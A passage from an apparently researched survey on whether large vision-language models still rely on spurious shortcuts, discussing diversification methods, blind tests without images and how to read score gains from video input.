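Nobody seems to have published a test of DivDis, D-BAT or the gradient penalties on a large vision-language model, though such work would be easy to miss. The closest research is *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tries to make a model unlearn spurious correlations, and *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which includes a prompt that asks the model to describe possible spurious features before answering. Free-text answers may be one obstacle to diversification. DivDis compares how often its heads choose each of a few classes, which is much harder when two correct answers can use different words.

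### Has scale removed the shortcuts or hidden them?

There is a good argument that broad training data remove many shortcuts. A collection of billions of images almost certainly includes cows on beaches, so cows no longer always appear with grass, and a model that relies on the grass has a higher training loss. The results without images give this some support. Qwen3.5-9B lost 61 points on ordinary questions when the images were removed, which would not happen to a model that mostly ignored them.

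The opposite view is that large models have replaced crude shortcuts with better-informed ones. VQA-CP could reverse the link between "what sport" and "tennis" because its makers had the training data and could count the answers. Nobody can do that for a model whose training data is undisclosed. Its priors may also combine many details of the question, and they are right so often that ordinary tests rarely expose them. The rising scores on questions about videos that the models were not shown fit this view. Zhang and colleagues add that newer and larger models often gain little or nothing more from the video than their predecessors did.

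That last comparison is less worrying than it looks, because a model that gets more questions right from the text alone has fewer left for the video to improve. Suppose an old model scores 50% without the video and 75% with it, and a new one scores 60% and 85%. The video adds 25 points in both cases, but that gain is half of what the old model missed without the video and 62.5% of what the new one missed.

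A more basic limit of blind tests is that they measure what a model can guess without an image, not what it does when it has one. Knowing that climbers use ropes is a fault only if the model still answers "a rope" when the video shows a ladder. According to *Mirage Probes*, Asadi and colleagues hypothesise that the process behind mirages also operates when the image is present. The blind scores therefore show that many benchmarks are poor tests of vision, but they don't show how often models fail to use the images they are given.
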